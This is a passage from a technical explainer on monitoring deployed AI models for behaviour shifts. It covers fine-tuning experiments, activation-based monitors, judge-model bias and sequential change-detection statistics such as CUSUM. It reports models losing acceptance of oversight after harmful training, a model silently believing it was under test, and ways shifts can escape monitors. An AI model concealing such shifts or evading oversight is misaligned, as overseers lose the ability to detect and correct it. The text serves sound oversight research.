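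A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, the shift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of reasoning. Meaningless filler of the same length also seemed to hide some of the shift, though less, and that result is uncertain. Under 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer, so the model was rarely reasoning its way to a bad conclusion and then concealing it. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning restores the effect of the original safety training.

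A monitor's score therefore partly measures the reasoning setting. Suppose a company updates a model's weights one month and lowers its default reasoning effort the next, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in March 2026. A shift caused by the new weights might appear only after the effort is lowered, and investigators would naturally blame the setting. Regularly testing the model with reasoning on and off would help them avoid that mistake.

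Averaging across dimensions can also hide a shift. In a preliminary run, Kaplan combined seven dimensions of alignment into one score. After fully harmful training, this score fell by only 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, so it showed no clear change. But the self-interest score fell by about 18 points and the score for acceptance of oversight by about 16, though the second drop was borderline. Kaplan wrote new questions for these two dimensions, and the self-interest score fell again, by 12 points. A smaller drop was likely the second time, because Kaplan had picked this dimension for its large first result. Keeping a separate score for each dimension avoids the averaging problem but gives a company more scores that can raise false alarms.

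These measurements come from two small open-weight models that were deliberately fine-tuned, and Kaplan did not test any provider's update. The probes are also easy to recognize as tests, and two judges rated them 6 out of 7 on average for how test-like they looked. However, answers to the more test-like questions on self-interest shifted no less than the others. The paired design also requires both versions to answer the same questions, which doesn't normally happen in live traffic, so the shifts detectable there with the same number of replies may be larger or smaller.

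### Reading activations

An internal reading like the one in the table starts from a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions of this kind. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, found directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and sycophancy. For each trait they wrote five system prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, and combined each prompt with 30 questions. If $\bar{\mathbf h}^+$ and $\bar{\mathbf h}^-$ are the average activations in the two groups, the direction for trait $t$ is

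$$\mathbf d_t = \frac{\bar{\mathbf h}^+ - \bar{\mathbf h}^-}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf h}^+ - \bar{\mathbf h}^- \rVert}.$$

They then ran 115 neutral prompts through each later version $k$ of the model and measured how far its average activation had moved from the original along that direction:

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = (\bar{\mathbf h}^{(k)} - \bar{\mathbf h}^{(0)}) \cdot \mathbf d_t.$$

A statistical model used the seven measurements to predict how often each version would give misaligned answers. It missed 4 of 217 dangerous versions and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. A single persona vector for "evil" missed 8 but wrongly flagged 64. But the seven-trait readings seldom gave advance warning. In 16 of 24 dangerous training runs, they crossed the alarm threshold at the same saved version as the answers did. They crossed it earlier in four runs and later in four.

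Once the monitor is ready, each check takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write answers for a judge to read. Calibration takes much more because it requires many training runs with scored answers, and it may not carry over to a new model. A monitor calibrated on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters missed every dangerous version of one 14-billion-parameter model, and still missed 16% of them after Nghiem and colleagues recalibrated it. A company that released an entirely new model under an old name might therefore have to rebuild the monitor just when it needed to use it.

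Kaplan used the same method for the internal readings in the table, and they moved steadily while the answers given after reasoning did not. But training on correct medical advice moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful content added afterward did, without making the model less aligned on self-interest. So these readings are better evidence that a model has changed than that it has become worse.

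The case for monitoring models' internal activity gets stronger as they write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

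*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such translation tool, the natural language autoencoder, which is built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee a faithful description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was taking a test but did not say so. To track such beliefs over time, a monitor would still have to turn the descriptions into a score, for example by having a judge count how many mention a test.

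### When the judge is wrong, or changes

Kaplan argues that a monitor doesn't need a judge more capable than the model, because any constant bias cancels in a before-and-after comparison. For a yes-or-no score, this is only partly true. Suppose that the judge recognizes a share $s$ of flattering replies and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others. If the true rate of flattery is $p$, the measured rate is

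$$m = sp + f(1-p) = f + (s-f)p.$$

When the true rate changes from $p_0$ to $p_1$ and the judge's error rates stay the same, the measured change is

$$m_1 - m_0 = (s-f)(p_1-p_0).$$

The constant $f$ cancels, but the factor $s-f$ makes the shift look smaller, which delays detection. In Kaplan's check on medical advice, the judge recognized 77% of known-harmful answers and wrongly flagged none of the correct ones. After fully harmful training, with reasoning off, it labeled 54% of answers harmful. If those rates held throughout, the true rate would be about 70%.

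The argument fails if the judge can't detect the change. If it flags a new kind of flattery no more often than ordinary replies, then $s = f$ for that kind and the measured rate stays flat. The argument also fails if the judge's error rates depend on how the model writes. Kaplan's judge had trouble with replies that misunderstood the question, but still had to assign them to a category. In one comparison, an unchanged Qwen model appeared 2.8 points less aligned on a later server than on the first. Excluding those replies reduced the difference to 0.3 points. The null test compares two samples from the same model, so it can't show whether the judge's errors would stay constant after the model's style changed.

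The judge is also a deployed model, and its behavior can shift suddenly if the monitor calls it by a model name that the provider updates. When harmful behavior is rare, a small change in the judge can affect the share of flagged conversations more than a large change in the behavior itself. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is harmful, and the judge flags 78% of harmful conversations and 1% of the rest. It then flags 1.08% of all conversations. If harmful conversations become twice as common, that figure rises to 1.15%. If instead an update raises the judge's false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1%, the figure rises to 1.18%.

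Pinning the judge's version, or running an open-weight judge on the company's own servers, makes this less likely. The company can also have the judge rescore a fixed set of old replies every day. Those replies never change, so a lasting jump in their scores must come from the judge or the software around it. Before switching judges, the company can run the old and new ones on the same replies to measure the difference. Kaplan recommends keeping every reply so that a better judge can score it later, but for live conversations this would conflict with limits on how long a company may store them.

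The problem is harder to avoid when Claude assesses its own replies, because every update to its weights also changes the judge. An update that made Claude more willing to help with harmful requests might also make it more lenient when assessing that help, which could partly hide the change in the flagged rate. Having the new version assess old conversations would reveal a general change in leniency, but not how it judges kinds of replies that the old version never wrote.

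## How does a sequential detector decide when to raise an alarm?

Testing a score at regular intervals can produce frequent false alarms. Suppose a company scores 100 replies an hour and its judge model flags 2% of them as flattering at baseline. Chance alone would produce five or more flagged replies in about 5% of hours, so an alarm at five amounts to an hourly test at the usual 5% significance level. Even if nothing ever changes, this rule gives a false alarm about every 20 hours. More generally, Ross, Tasoulis and Adams (2012) explain in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* that a chance $\alpha$ of a false alarm at each step means an average run length (ARL) of $1/\alpha$ steps.

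The company could instead raise an alarm only when an hour has at least eight flagged replies, which would cut false alarms to about one every 45 days. But if the flagged rate then doubled to 4%, the alarm would take 21 hours on average. Before then, three or four hours would typically have six or seven flagged replies, and none of them would trigger the alarm.

Better detectors still follow Xie's general rule but differ in how they compute the running statistic and how much past data it includes.

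### Shewhart charts and moving averages

The hourly count is a kind of Shewhart chart. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2011) traces the field to factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, when Walter Shewhart's charts became popular. The standard chart raises an alarm when a single measurement falls more than three standard deviations from the baseline average. If measurements are normally distributed, this produces a false alarm about once every 370 measurements.

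Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give a more general version based on the log-likelihood ratio,

$$\ell(x) = \ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)},$$

where $f_0(x)$ is the probability of a score $x$ before the change and $f_1(x)$ its probability afterward. (For continuous scores, these are probability densities.) The ratio measures the evidence in one score. It is positive if the score is more likely after the change and negative if it is more likely before. The chart raises an alarm as soon as $\ell(X_n) > b$ for the latest score $X_n$.

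A Shewhart chart bases each decision on the latest observation alone. No other rule with the same false-alarm rate has a better chance of catching a change at the first observation after it, but if the chart misses the change then, it can't combine that observation with later ones. The chart is also useless for single yes-or-no scores, because with only two possible values, either every flagged reply raises an alarm or none does. The company has to group replies into batches, and then it can't react until a batch is complete.

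The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) keeps some of the past:

$$Z_n = \lambda X_n + (1-\lambda) Z_{n-1}.$$

The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how fast old scores fade. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the latest score has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and the one ten steps back about 2%. The detector only has to store the current average, $Z_n$. Chance highs and lows partly cancel in this average, so with $\lambda = 0.2$ and independent scores, its standard deviation settles at a third of theirs. The alarm limits can therefore be much closer to the baseline, so that a small but lasting shift will cross them. A larger $\lambda$ makes the chart quicker to catch big shifts but slower to catch small ones. The method doesn't require a guess about the scores after a change, but setting the limits does require knowing the baseline's mean and standard deviation.

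### From Wald's test to CUSUM

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, studied the simpler problem of deciding which of two known distributions all the scores come from. Wald's test adds up the evidence, $S_n = \ell(X_1) + \dots + \ell(X_n)$, and takes another score until the sum reaches an upper boundary, which favors $f_1$, or a lower one, which favors $f_0$. It decides quickly when the data are clear. To tell a flagged rate of 2% from one of 4%, with a 5% chance of error either way, a test with a fixed sample size needs more than 750 replies, while Wald's test needs roughly 400 on average, whichever rate is true.

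The test doesn't suit monitoring as it stands, because a deployed system may behave normally for a million replies and then change. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

$$W_n = \max\bigl(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(X_n)\bigr), \qquad W_0 = 0,$$

with an alarm when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$. As Polunchenko (2016), in *A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart*, recounts, Page noticed that this is the same as running Wald's test over and over with the lower boundary at zero. Whenever the sum falls to zero, one test ends in favor of "no change" and the next begins.

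If a detector is designed to catch a rise in flagged replies from 2% to 4%, each flagged reply adds $\ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693$ to its score, because a flagged reply is twice as likely after the change. An unflagged reply is slightly less likely after the change, so it lowers the score by 0.0206, since $\ln(0.96/0.98) = -0.0206$. It therefore takes 34 unflagged replies to cancel one flagged reply. If the threshold is 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million, a result presented by Xie and colleagues guarantees an ARL of at least a million replies. The actual ARL in this example is much higher, about 200 million replies.

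The table follows the sum through 134 replies.

| Replies | What the judge found | CUSUM afterward | Plain sum afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | none flagged | 0 | −0.82 |
| 41 | flagged | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| 42–61 | none flagged | 0.28 | −0.54 |
| 62 | flagged | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| 63–122 | none flagged | 0 (from reply 110) | −1.09 |
| 123 | flagged | 0.69 | −0.39 |
| 124–133 | none flagged | 0.49 | −0.60 |
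| 134 | flagged | 1.18 | 0.09 |

Five flagged replies in a row after the last line would bring the CUSUM to 4.65, still well short of an alarm. Twenty flagged replies in a row would trigger an alarm even if the CUSUM started at zero.

The last column shows the sum without the reset. At the baseline rate of 2%, it falls by an average of 0.0063 per reply, so after 10,000 normal replies it is near −63. If the rate then rises to 4%, the sum climbs by an average of 0.0079 per reply and takes nearly 10,000 more replies to reach 13.8. The CUSUM takes roughly 1,700 because it starts at or near zero. Without the reset, a long record of good behavior would delay the alarm, even though that record is little evidence of whether today's update has gone wrong.

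With a threshold of about 6.3, CUSUM gives false alarms as rarely as the rule that waits for eight flagged replies in an hour. But it detects the rise to 4% after an average of about 700 replies, or seven hours, while the hourly rule takes an average of 21 hours.

Hospitals face the same problem when they count deaths or complications. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a CUSUM that Steiner and colleagues introduced in 2000. It scores each patient 1 if they had a bad outcome within a set number of days and 0 otherwise. A risk-adjusted version gives each patient a separate baseline probability of a bad outcome, so that a run of very sick patients does not look like a decline in care.

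### What the sum shows about when and which way

CUSUM can be written in another way, as the largest total of evidence over every possible starting point:

$$W_n = \max_{1 \le k \le n+1} \sum_{i=k}^{n} \ell(X_i).$$

For $k=n+1$ the sum is empty and equals zero. In effect, the detector compares every possible starting point for the change and keeps the largest sum, but it stores only one number. This also gives an estimate of the change point, which Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, places immediately after the sum was last zero. If the run in the table reached an alarm without another reset, the estimate would be reply 123.

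The estimated date of the change can be wrong by several observations. In a worked example in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the average of simulated measurements rises by about 1.3 standard deviations at the eighth observation. No single point leaves the three-standard-deviation limits, but the CUSUM raises an alarm at the twelfth observation. The CUSUM was last at zero at the first observation, so this method would date the change to the second, six observations too early. Engineers who use the date to identify a suspect update should consider releases both before and after it.

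A CUSUM of this kind also looks for change in one direction only. To detect a fall in flattery from 2% to 1%, the company would need a second sum, in which a flagged reply subtracts 0.693 and an unflagged one adds 0.0102. Even if flattery stopped altogether, this sum would need about 1,360 replies to climb from zero to 13.8, because the absence of a rare event is weak evidence. Running both sums also means more false alarms. Bourazas gives the rule for combining them,

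$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{ARL}} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{ARL}^{+}} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{ARL}^{-}},$$

so two one-sided detectors with an ARL of 400 each have an ARL of 200 together.

### How much faster is it, and when is a simple chart enough?

For normally distributed scores, statisticians usually write the upward CUSUM as

$$C_n = \max(0,\; C_{n-1} + Y_n - k),$$

where $Y_n$ is the score's distance above the baseline average in standard deviations. The best choice for $k$ is half the shift that the detector is meant to catch. This is the log-likelihood version on a different scale. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares two-sided detectors on shifts of various sizes. The CUSUM has $k = 0.5$ and a threshold of 5, and the first row gives the ARL. The other rows give the average number of observations until an alarm when the shift is there from the start.

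| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | EWMA, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 370.40 | 465.44 | 465.48 | 370.37 |
| 0.5 | 155.22 | 38.00 | 40.36 | 58.45 |
| 1 | 43.89 | 10.38 | 10.36 | 12.71 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 4.01 | 3.71 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.57 | 2.36 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 1.02 | 1.69 | 1.46 | 1.10 |

The Shewhart chart takes about 44 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while the CUSUM takes about 10 and also gives fewer false alarms. After such a shift, each observation has only a 2.3% chance of landing outside the Shewhart limits. The CUSUM rises by an average of half a unit per observation, so it reaches its alarm threshold of 5 after about ten. If each observation is an hourly average, the CUSUM raises the alarm nearly a day and a half sooner. For shifts of this size, the EWMA with $\lambda = 0.2$ performs almost exactly like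 the CUSUM, so a company that already uses moving averages would gain little by switching.

The Shewhart chart detects large jumps faster than the CUSUM, though it is slower for small shifts. For a jump of three standard deviations, it takes 2.00 observations on average, compared with 2.57 for the CUSUM. Bourazas shows that a Shewhart chart with three-standard-deviation limits is a CUSUM with $k = 3$ and a threshold of zero, so it is best suited to shifts of six standard deviations.

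A simple chart is enough when the jump is large compared with the normal variation and affects most of the replies in a batch. Grok's off-topic replies about South Africa in May 2025 were such a jump, and a rise in flattery from 2% to 50% would be another. The hourly rule with a limit of eight would almost certainly catch that rise at the end of the first full hour. Anthropic's routing error in August 2025, by contrast, affected only a small percentage of requests at first. Both *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* and Bourazas describe running a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM side by side to cover small and large shifts. Running both will give more false alarms than running either alone unless someone raises the thresholds.

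After a repair, the CUSUM can restart halfway to its threshold instead of at zero, so that it raises an alarm sooner if the repair hasn't worked. With the settings in the table, this head start cuts the average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 observations to 6.35 and lowers the ARL only from 465 to 430. A company that had just rolled back a bad update could use it to check that the old behavior had returned.

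### What can mislead a CUSUM

The weights in the flattery example are calculated for a baseline rate of exactly 2%. The sum tends to rise whenever the true rate is above about 2.9%, where the two weights balance. If the company estimated its baseline from only 1,000 replies, the standard error would be 0.44 percentage points, and a true rate of 3% would not be very surprising. At that rate, the sum would tend to rise and trigger alarms even though the model's behavior had not changed. With 10,000 baseline replies, the standard error would be 0.14 points, and a true rate of 3% would be very unlikely.

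Another remedy is to widen the limits. In an example from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, an EWMA with $\lambda = 0.2$ has limits 2.94 of its own standard deviations from the average when the baseline is known. When the baseline is estimated from 100 observations, the limits must be 3.38 standard deviations from the average to give 90% confidence that the ARL is at least 465. Wider limits also make detection somewhat slower.

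Dependence between scores causes problems here too. In Bourazas's example, a CUSUM has an ARL of 200 when scores are independent, but only 38 when each score carries over half of the previous one's deviation from the average. The usual remedy is to predict each score from the earlier ones and run the CUSUM on the prediction errors. How well this works depends on how accurate the predictions are.

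An alarm also doesn't prove that the average has moved. In another of Bourazas's examples, the average stays put while the standard deviation doubles, and the upward CUSUM, which has an ARL of 200 without a change, raises an alarm after about 15 observations. This is useful to someone who wants to detect any change, but a report that the model "has become more flattering" could be wrong, so it is worth looking at the scores before making that claim.

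The choice of $f_0$ and $f_1$ matters more as scores get more complicated. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies CUSUM within a single reply, where the change point is the token at which a model starts making things up. A version that assumed normal distributions for 33 features of the text took 41 tokens to raise an alarm, far above the theoretical minimum, because the assumption was a poor fit. The paper's alternative is a neural network trained to estimate the log-likelihood ratio directly. Training it requires examples labeled with the change point, which a company watching for an unfamiliar kind of shift won't have.

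### Adding up every possible starting date

CUSUM keeps only the most convincing starting date for the change. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the evidence for all of them. It uses the likelihood ratio itself, $\Lambda_n = f_1(X_n)/f_0(X_n)$, rather than its logarithm:

$$R_n = (1 + R_{n-1})\,\Lambda_n, \qquad R_0 = 0,$$

with an alarm when $R_n$ reaches a threshold. The 1 brings in the possibility that the change began with the current score. In the flattery example, a flagged reply doubles the total and an unflagged one multiplies it by about 0.98. After two unflagged replies and a flagged one, $R_n$ goes from 0 to 0.98, 1.94 and 5.88. Again, the computer stores a single number.

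The procedure grew out of a Bayesian one, which starts from an assumed probability that the change will happen at each step. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky describe how Albert Shiryaev used the same probability for every step and raised an alarm once the updated probability that a change had already occurred was high enough. As the assumed probability per step shrinks toward zero, Shiryaev's statistic approaches $R_n$. For a deployed model, a constant probability is a crude assumption, because many changes arrive with a release. A company that knows its release dates could assign more probability to those moments, but it would still have to allow for bugs that appear between releases.

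In practice, the choice between CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts matters less than the choice of score. Both come close to the shortest possible delay when false alarms must be very rare. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) explains that CUSUM performs better in the worst case, in which the sum is at its lowest when the change comes. Shiryaev–Roberts has a shorter delay when averaged over all the times the change might occur. This average seems to better fit a service that runs for months, restarts its detector after each false alarm, and eventually changes.

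### When the size of the shift is unknown

Every version of CUSUM so far needs a target, such as a rise to 4%. If the rate goes to 20% instead, the detector will still raise an alarm, but it will undervalue the evidence. The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) tries every size of shift as well as every starting date. If $\theta$ stands for the unknown rate after the change, the statistic is

$$G_n = \max_{1 \le k \le n+1}\; \sup_{\theta}\; \sum_{i=k}^{n} \ln\frac{f_\theta(X_i)}{f_0(X_i)}.$$

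Suppose that the judge flags 10 of the last 50 replies. The GLR uses the rate that fits them best, 20%, which gives evidence of 14.9, enough to cross a threshold of 13.8. The CUSUM designed for a rise to 4% would gain only 6.1 from the same replies. This comparison slightly overstates the GLR's advantage. Choosing the best-fitting rate after seeing the data produces apparent evidence from pure noise more often, so the GLR needs a higher threshold to keep the same ARL.

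Computation is a bigger drawback. Xie and colleagues point out that the GLR generally has no simple recursion. The best-fitting rate differs between starting points and can change with each new reply, so the detector has to keep going back over the record. A service that scored a million replies a day would have a million possible starting points by the end of the first day.

One solution is to consider only recent starting points, but a window that is too short usually gathers too little evidence of a small shift. After a rise from 2% to 4%, 1,000 replies supply 7.9 units of evidence on average, so a window of that length would usually miss the rise at a threshold of 13.8. Another solution is to limit the choice to a few rates, say 3%, 4%, 8% and 20%, and run an ordinary CUSUM for each. This restores the simple recursion, and a true rate of 6% would still trigger the CUSUM for 4% or 8% reasonably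 fast. A third approach replaces the best-fitting size with a weighted average over all sizes, but it too generally lacks a simple recursion.

The GLR still requires a known baseline and a formula for the distribution of scores at each possible $\theta$. For a yes-or-no score, the flagged rate is enough to specify this formula. For embeddings or a judge's ratings on a ten-point scale, the formula may be hard to write down. This is one reason for the interest in e-detectors, which are built from bets against "no change".

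## How fast can a shift be caught for a given rate of false alarms?

Raising a detector's threshold makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. With CUSUM, making false alarms ten times rarer adds a fixed number of replies to the average delay, however rare false alarms already are. That number depends on how strongly the shift affects the scores. Delay can be measured in more than one way, so we first need to specify which measure we mean.

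### Three definitions of the fastest detector

The detection delay depends on when the change happens and on the scores just before it. If a chance run of flagged replies has pushed the CUSUM halfway to its threshold, the alarm will come sooner than if the sum is at zero. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) point out in *Beyond boundaries* that no detector with a given average run length (ARL) has the shortest average delay for every possible change point. Statisticians therefore choose one summary of the delays and look for the detector that minimizes it.

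Shiryaev's version, from the early 1960s, treats the change point $\kappa$ as random, with known probabilities. The aim is to choose an alarm time $\tau$ that minimizes the average delay $E[(\tau-\kappa)^+]$, counting early alarms as zero delay, while keeping the chance of a false alarm, $P(\tau<\kappa)$, below a limit $\alpha$. Shiryaev's Bayesian procedure, the forerunner of Shiryaev–Roberts, is the exact solution when a change that hasn't happened yet has the same chance of beginning at each new observation.

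A company may have no idea what probabilities to use. In 1971 the American statistician Gary Lorden made no assumption about when the change comes and judged detectors by their worst case:

$$\sup_{\kappa}\;\operatorname{ess\,sup}\;E_\kappa\bigl[(\tau-\kappa)^+ \mid X_1,\dots,X_{\kappa-1}\bigr].$$

The expectation is the average delay given the scores before the change. The "ess sup" takes the worst case over those earlier scores, ignoring sets of scores with probability zero, and the outer "sup" takes the worst case over change points. Lorden's problem is to minimize this worst-case delay among detectors whose ARL is at least some target $A$. Lorden proved that CUSUM approaches the best possible result as $A$ grows, and in 1986 George Moustakides proved that it is exactly optimal for every $A$. Moustakides's theorem requires the scores to be independent and their distributions before and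 after the change to be known exactly.

In 1985 Pollak proposed a less pessimistic measure that averages over the earlier scores and keeps only the worst change point:

$$\sup_{\kappa}\;E_\kappa[\tau-\kappa \mid \tau\ge\kappa].$$

Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013), in *Quickest Change-Point Detection*, consider Pollak's criterion better suited to practice, but at the time nobody had solved his problem in general. The choice of criterion matters little for CUSUM, because its worst-case delay is the same under both. The sum can't fall below zero, so the alarm takes longest when the sum is at zero as the shift begins. The worst case is therefore easy to simulate by starting the sum at zero, feeding it post-change scores, and averaging the time to the alarm over many runs (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012, *Quickest Change Detection*).

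Minimizing average delay is the wrong goal when a shift may end soon. xAI reversed its May 2025 prompt change within hours, so an alarm the next day would have come too late. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) raises this objection to all the criteria above. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) instead maximizes the chance of an alarm within a fixed window after the change, while still requiring a minimum ARL.

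### Why a threshold of b gives an ARL of at least e^b

While nothing has changed, the likelihood ratio of a reply averages exactly 1. In the running example, where the judge flags 2% of replies before the change and 4% after it, a flagged reply has a ratio of 2 and an unflagged one a ratio of 0.96/0.98. The average is

$$0.02 \times 2 + 0.98 \times \frac{0.96}{0.98} = 0.04 + 0.96 = 1.$$

The Shiryaev–Roberts total, $R_n = (1+R_{n-1})\Lambda_n$, therefore grows by 1 per reply on average. By a standard result, the optional stopping theorem, the same balance holds at the moment of a false alarm:

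$$E_\infty[R_\tau] = E_\infty[\tau],$$

where the subscript $\infty$ means that the change never comes. The right-hand side is the ARL. Now suppose that the alarm comes from a CUSUM with threshold $b$. The total $R_n$ adds up the likelihood ratios for every possible starting date, and CUSUM tracks the logarithm of the largest one. When that logarithm reaches $b$, the total must be at least $e^b$, so the ARL must be at least $e^b$ too.

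In an argument that Bartroff and Tartakovsky reproduce, Lorden treats CUSUM as a series of one-sided Wald tests, with a new test starting at every reply. Each test has at most an $e^{-b}$ chance of ever giving a false alarm, and Lorden showed that the first false alarm from the series then takes at least $e^b$ replies on average.

The threshold of 13.8 used earlier therefore guarantees an ARL of at least a million. The true ARL is much higher because neighboring starting dates share nearly all their evidence. When the largest term reaches the threshold, many others are nearly as large, so the total is far larger than the largest term alone.

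### Why delay is roughly ln(ARL) divided by the KL divergence

After the change, each reply adds evidence at an average rate called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a flagged rate that goes from $p_0$ to $p_1$, it is

$$D = p_1\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}.$$

A sum that climbs by $D$ per reply needs about $b/D$ replies to reach $b$. With $b = \ln(\text{ARL})$, this gives

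$$\text{average delay} \approx \frac{\ln(\text{ARL})}{D}.$$

For a rise from 2% to 4%, $D$ is 0.00793, and an ARL of a million gives a delay of 13.8/0.00793, or about 1,740 replies. A service that scores 1,000 replies an hour would catch the shift in under two hours, with false alarms at least 42 days apart on average. Making false alarms ten times rarer raises the threshold by $\ln 10 = 2.3$ and adds about 290 replies, or 17 minutes, to the delay.

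When the ARL, $A$, is very large, no detector can have a delay much shorter than $\ln(A)/D$ replies. Lorden proved this for his own measure of delay, and Lai later proved it for Pollak's. Suppose a detector reliably raises an alarm within $m$ replies of a change. Those replies typically carry $mD$ units of evidence, so they are about $e^{mD}$ times more likely after a change than before one. But unchanged traffic still produces similar stretches by chance, about once in every $e^{mD}$ starting points, and the detector will raise an alarm at those too. To keep the ARL at $A$, $m$ therefore has to be at least about $\ln(A)/D$.

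Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated Shiryaev's detector on normally distributed scores whose average rose by one standard deviation, with a 1% chance of the change beginning at each step. Cutting the probability of a false alarm by a factor of 100, from 0.056% to 0.00056%, lengthened the average delay from 18.6 observations to 27.6. This increase of 9.0 observations matches the formula's prediction.

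The formula is less accurate for the total delay than for such differences. A company that set its threshold by simulation could use about 8.5 instead of the guaranteed 13.8 and still have a true ARL of a million. It would then catch the rise to 4% in about 980 replies. For a rise to only 2.5%, the lower threshold would cut the average delay from 23,400 replies to about 9,000. The figures below use the guaranteed threshold, so they are conservative.

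### What lengthens the delay

The table assumes an ARL of a million scored replies, 1,000 scored replies an hour, and a CUSUM designed for the shift that occurs.

| Situation | KL divergence per scored reply | Average delay, in scored replies | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 50% | 1.27 | 11 | under a minute |
| 2% to 4% | 0.00793 | 1,740 | 1.7 hours |
| 2% to 4%, one of 200 metrics watched | 0.00793 | 2,410 | 2.4 hours |
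| 2% to 4%, baseline could be as high as 2.5% | 0.00392 | 3,530 | 3.5 hours |
| 2% to 4%, judge with 80% sensitivity and 5% false positives | 0.00173 | 8,000 | 8 hours |
| 2% to 4% in 16% of traffic, watched separately | 0.00793 | 10,900 in all traffic | 11 hours |
| 2% to 2.5% | 0.00059 | 23,400 | 23 hours |
| 2% to 4% in 16% of traffic, all traffic pooled | 0.00025 | 55,600 | 2.3 days |

The delay depends most on the size of the shift. For small shifts, the KL divergence is close to $(p_1-p_0)^2/\bigl(2p_0(1-p_0)\bigr)$, so halving the shift roughly quadruples the delay. A detector can therefore catch a large change almost at once but need a day to catch a slight one.

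**Errors by the judge.** With the imperfect judge, the flagged rate would rise from 6.5% to 8%. The judge's false positives delay detection more than its misses do. Detection would take about 2,190 replies with a judge that missed 20% of flattering replies but never flagged the others, and about 5,310 with one that caught every flattering reply but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. For rare behaviors, a company can often save more time by reducing its judge's false positives than by reducing its misses.

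If the company knows only that the old rate was somewhere between 2% and 2.5%, it has to treat a sustained rate of 2.5% as normal. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) shows that evidence of a shift then accumulates, in effect, at a rate equal to the smallest KL divergence between the new distribution and any baseline the company can't rule out. In this example, the uncertainty doubles the delay, so a longer baseline sample speeds up detection as well as preventing false alarms.

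The 16% figure comes from the worst hour of Anthropic's routing error in August 2025. Pooling all traffic dilutes the shift, so the overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.32%, and the delay grows roughly with the square of the dilution. A CUSUM run on the affected servers alone takes longer than 1.7 hours only because it gets 160 scored replies an hour instead of 1,000.

Splitting the traffic this way needn't produce more false alarms. If each group of servers has its own CUSUM with the same threshold, each detector processes only a fraction of the replies, and together they give about as many false alarms per million replies as one pooled detector. They are slower to catch a shift that affects all the traffic, so it makes sense to keep the pooled detector as well. Giving it half of the false-alarm allowance would add only about 90 replies to its delay. Choosing the groups is harder, because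 a fault will still be diluted if the replies it affects are spread across them.

If 200 metrics each have a detector with an ARL of a million replies, the detectors will together give a false alarm about every 5,000 replies, or five hours. To bring the combined rate back to one false alarm per million replies, each detector needs an ARL of 200 million. That adds $\ln 200 = 5.3$ to the threshold and about 670 replies to the delay. Even 2,000 metrics would add only about 960 replies. If the metrics tend to move together, there will be fewer separate false alarms and the thresholds can be a little lower.

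Keeping separate scores for self-interest, acceptance of oversight and other traits, as Kaplan's results suggest, therefore adds little delay. The bigger problem is the computation needed to score every reply on every metric. If a judge can score only a fixed number of replies an hour, and each metric needs its own call to the judge, then tracking 200 metrics instead of one means scoring a two-hundredth as many replies on each, and the delay in hours becomes about 200 times as long.

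More traffic shortens the delay in hours almost in proportion. A service that scored 10,000 replies an hour would need an ARL of 10 million to keep its false alarms 42 days apart on average, and would catch the rise to 4% after about 2,030 replies, or 12 minutes. These calculations cover only the time until the alarm, and they assume that somebody is already scoring the behavior that shifts.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

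A company can choose its ARL by putting a price on both kinds of error. Let $c_F$ be the cost of investigating a false alarm, $c_D$ the cost of each reply that passes between a change and its alarm, and $\rho$ the number of changes per reply, so that $\rho$ is one two-millionth if a change comes every two million replies. If changes are rare compared with the delay, the average cost per reply is about

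$$C(A) = \frac{c_F}{A} + \rho\, c_D\, \frac{\ln A}{D}.$$

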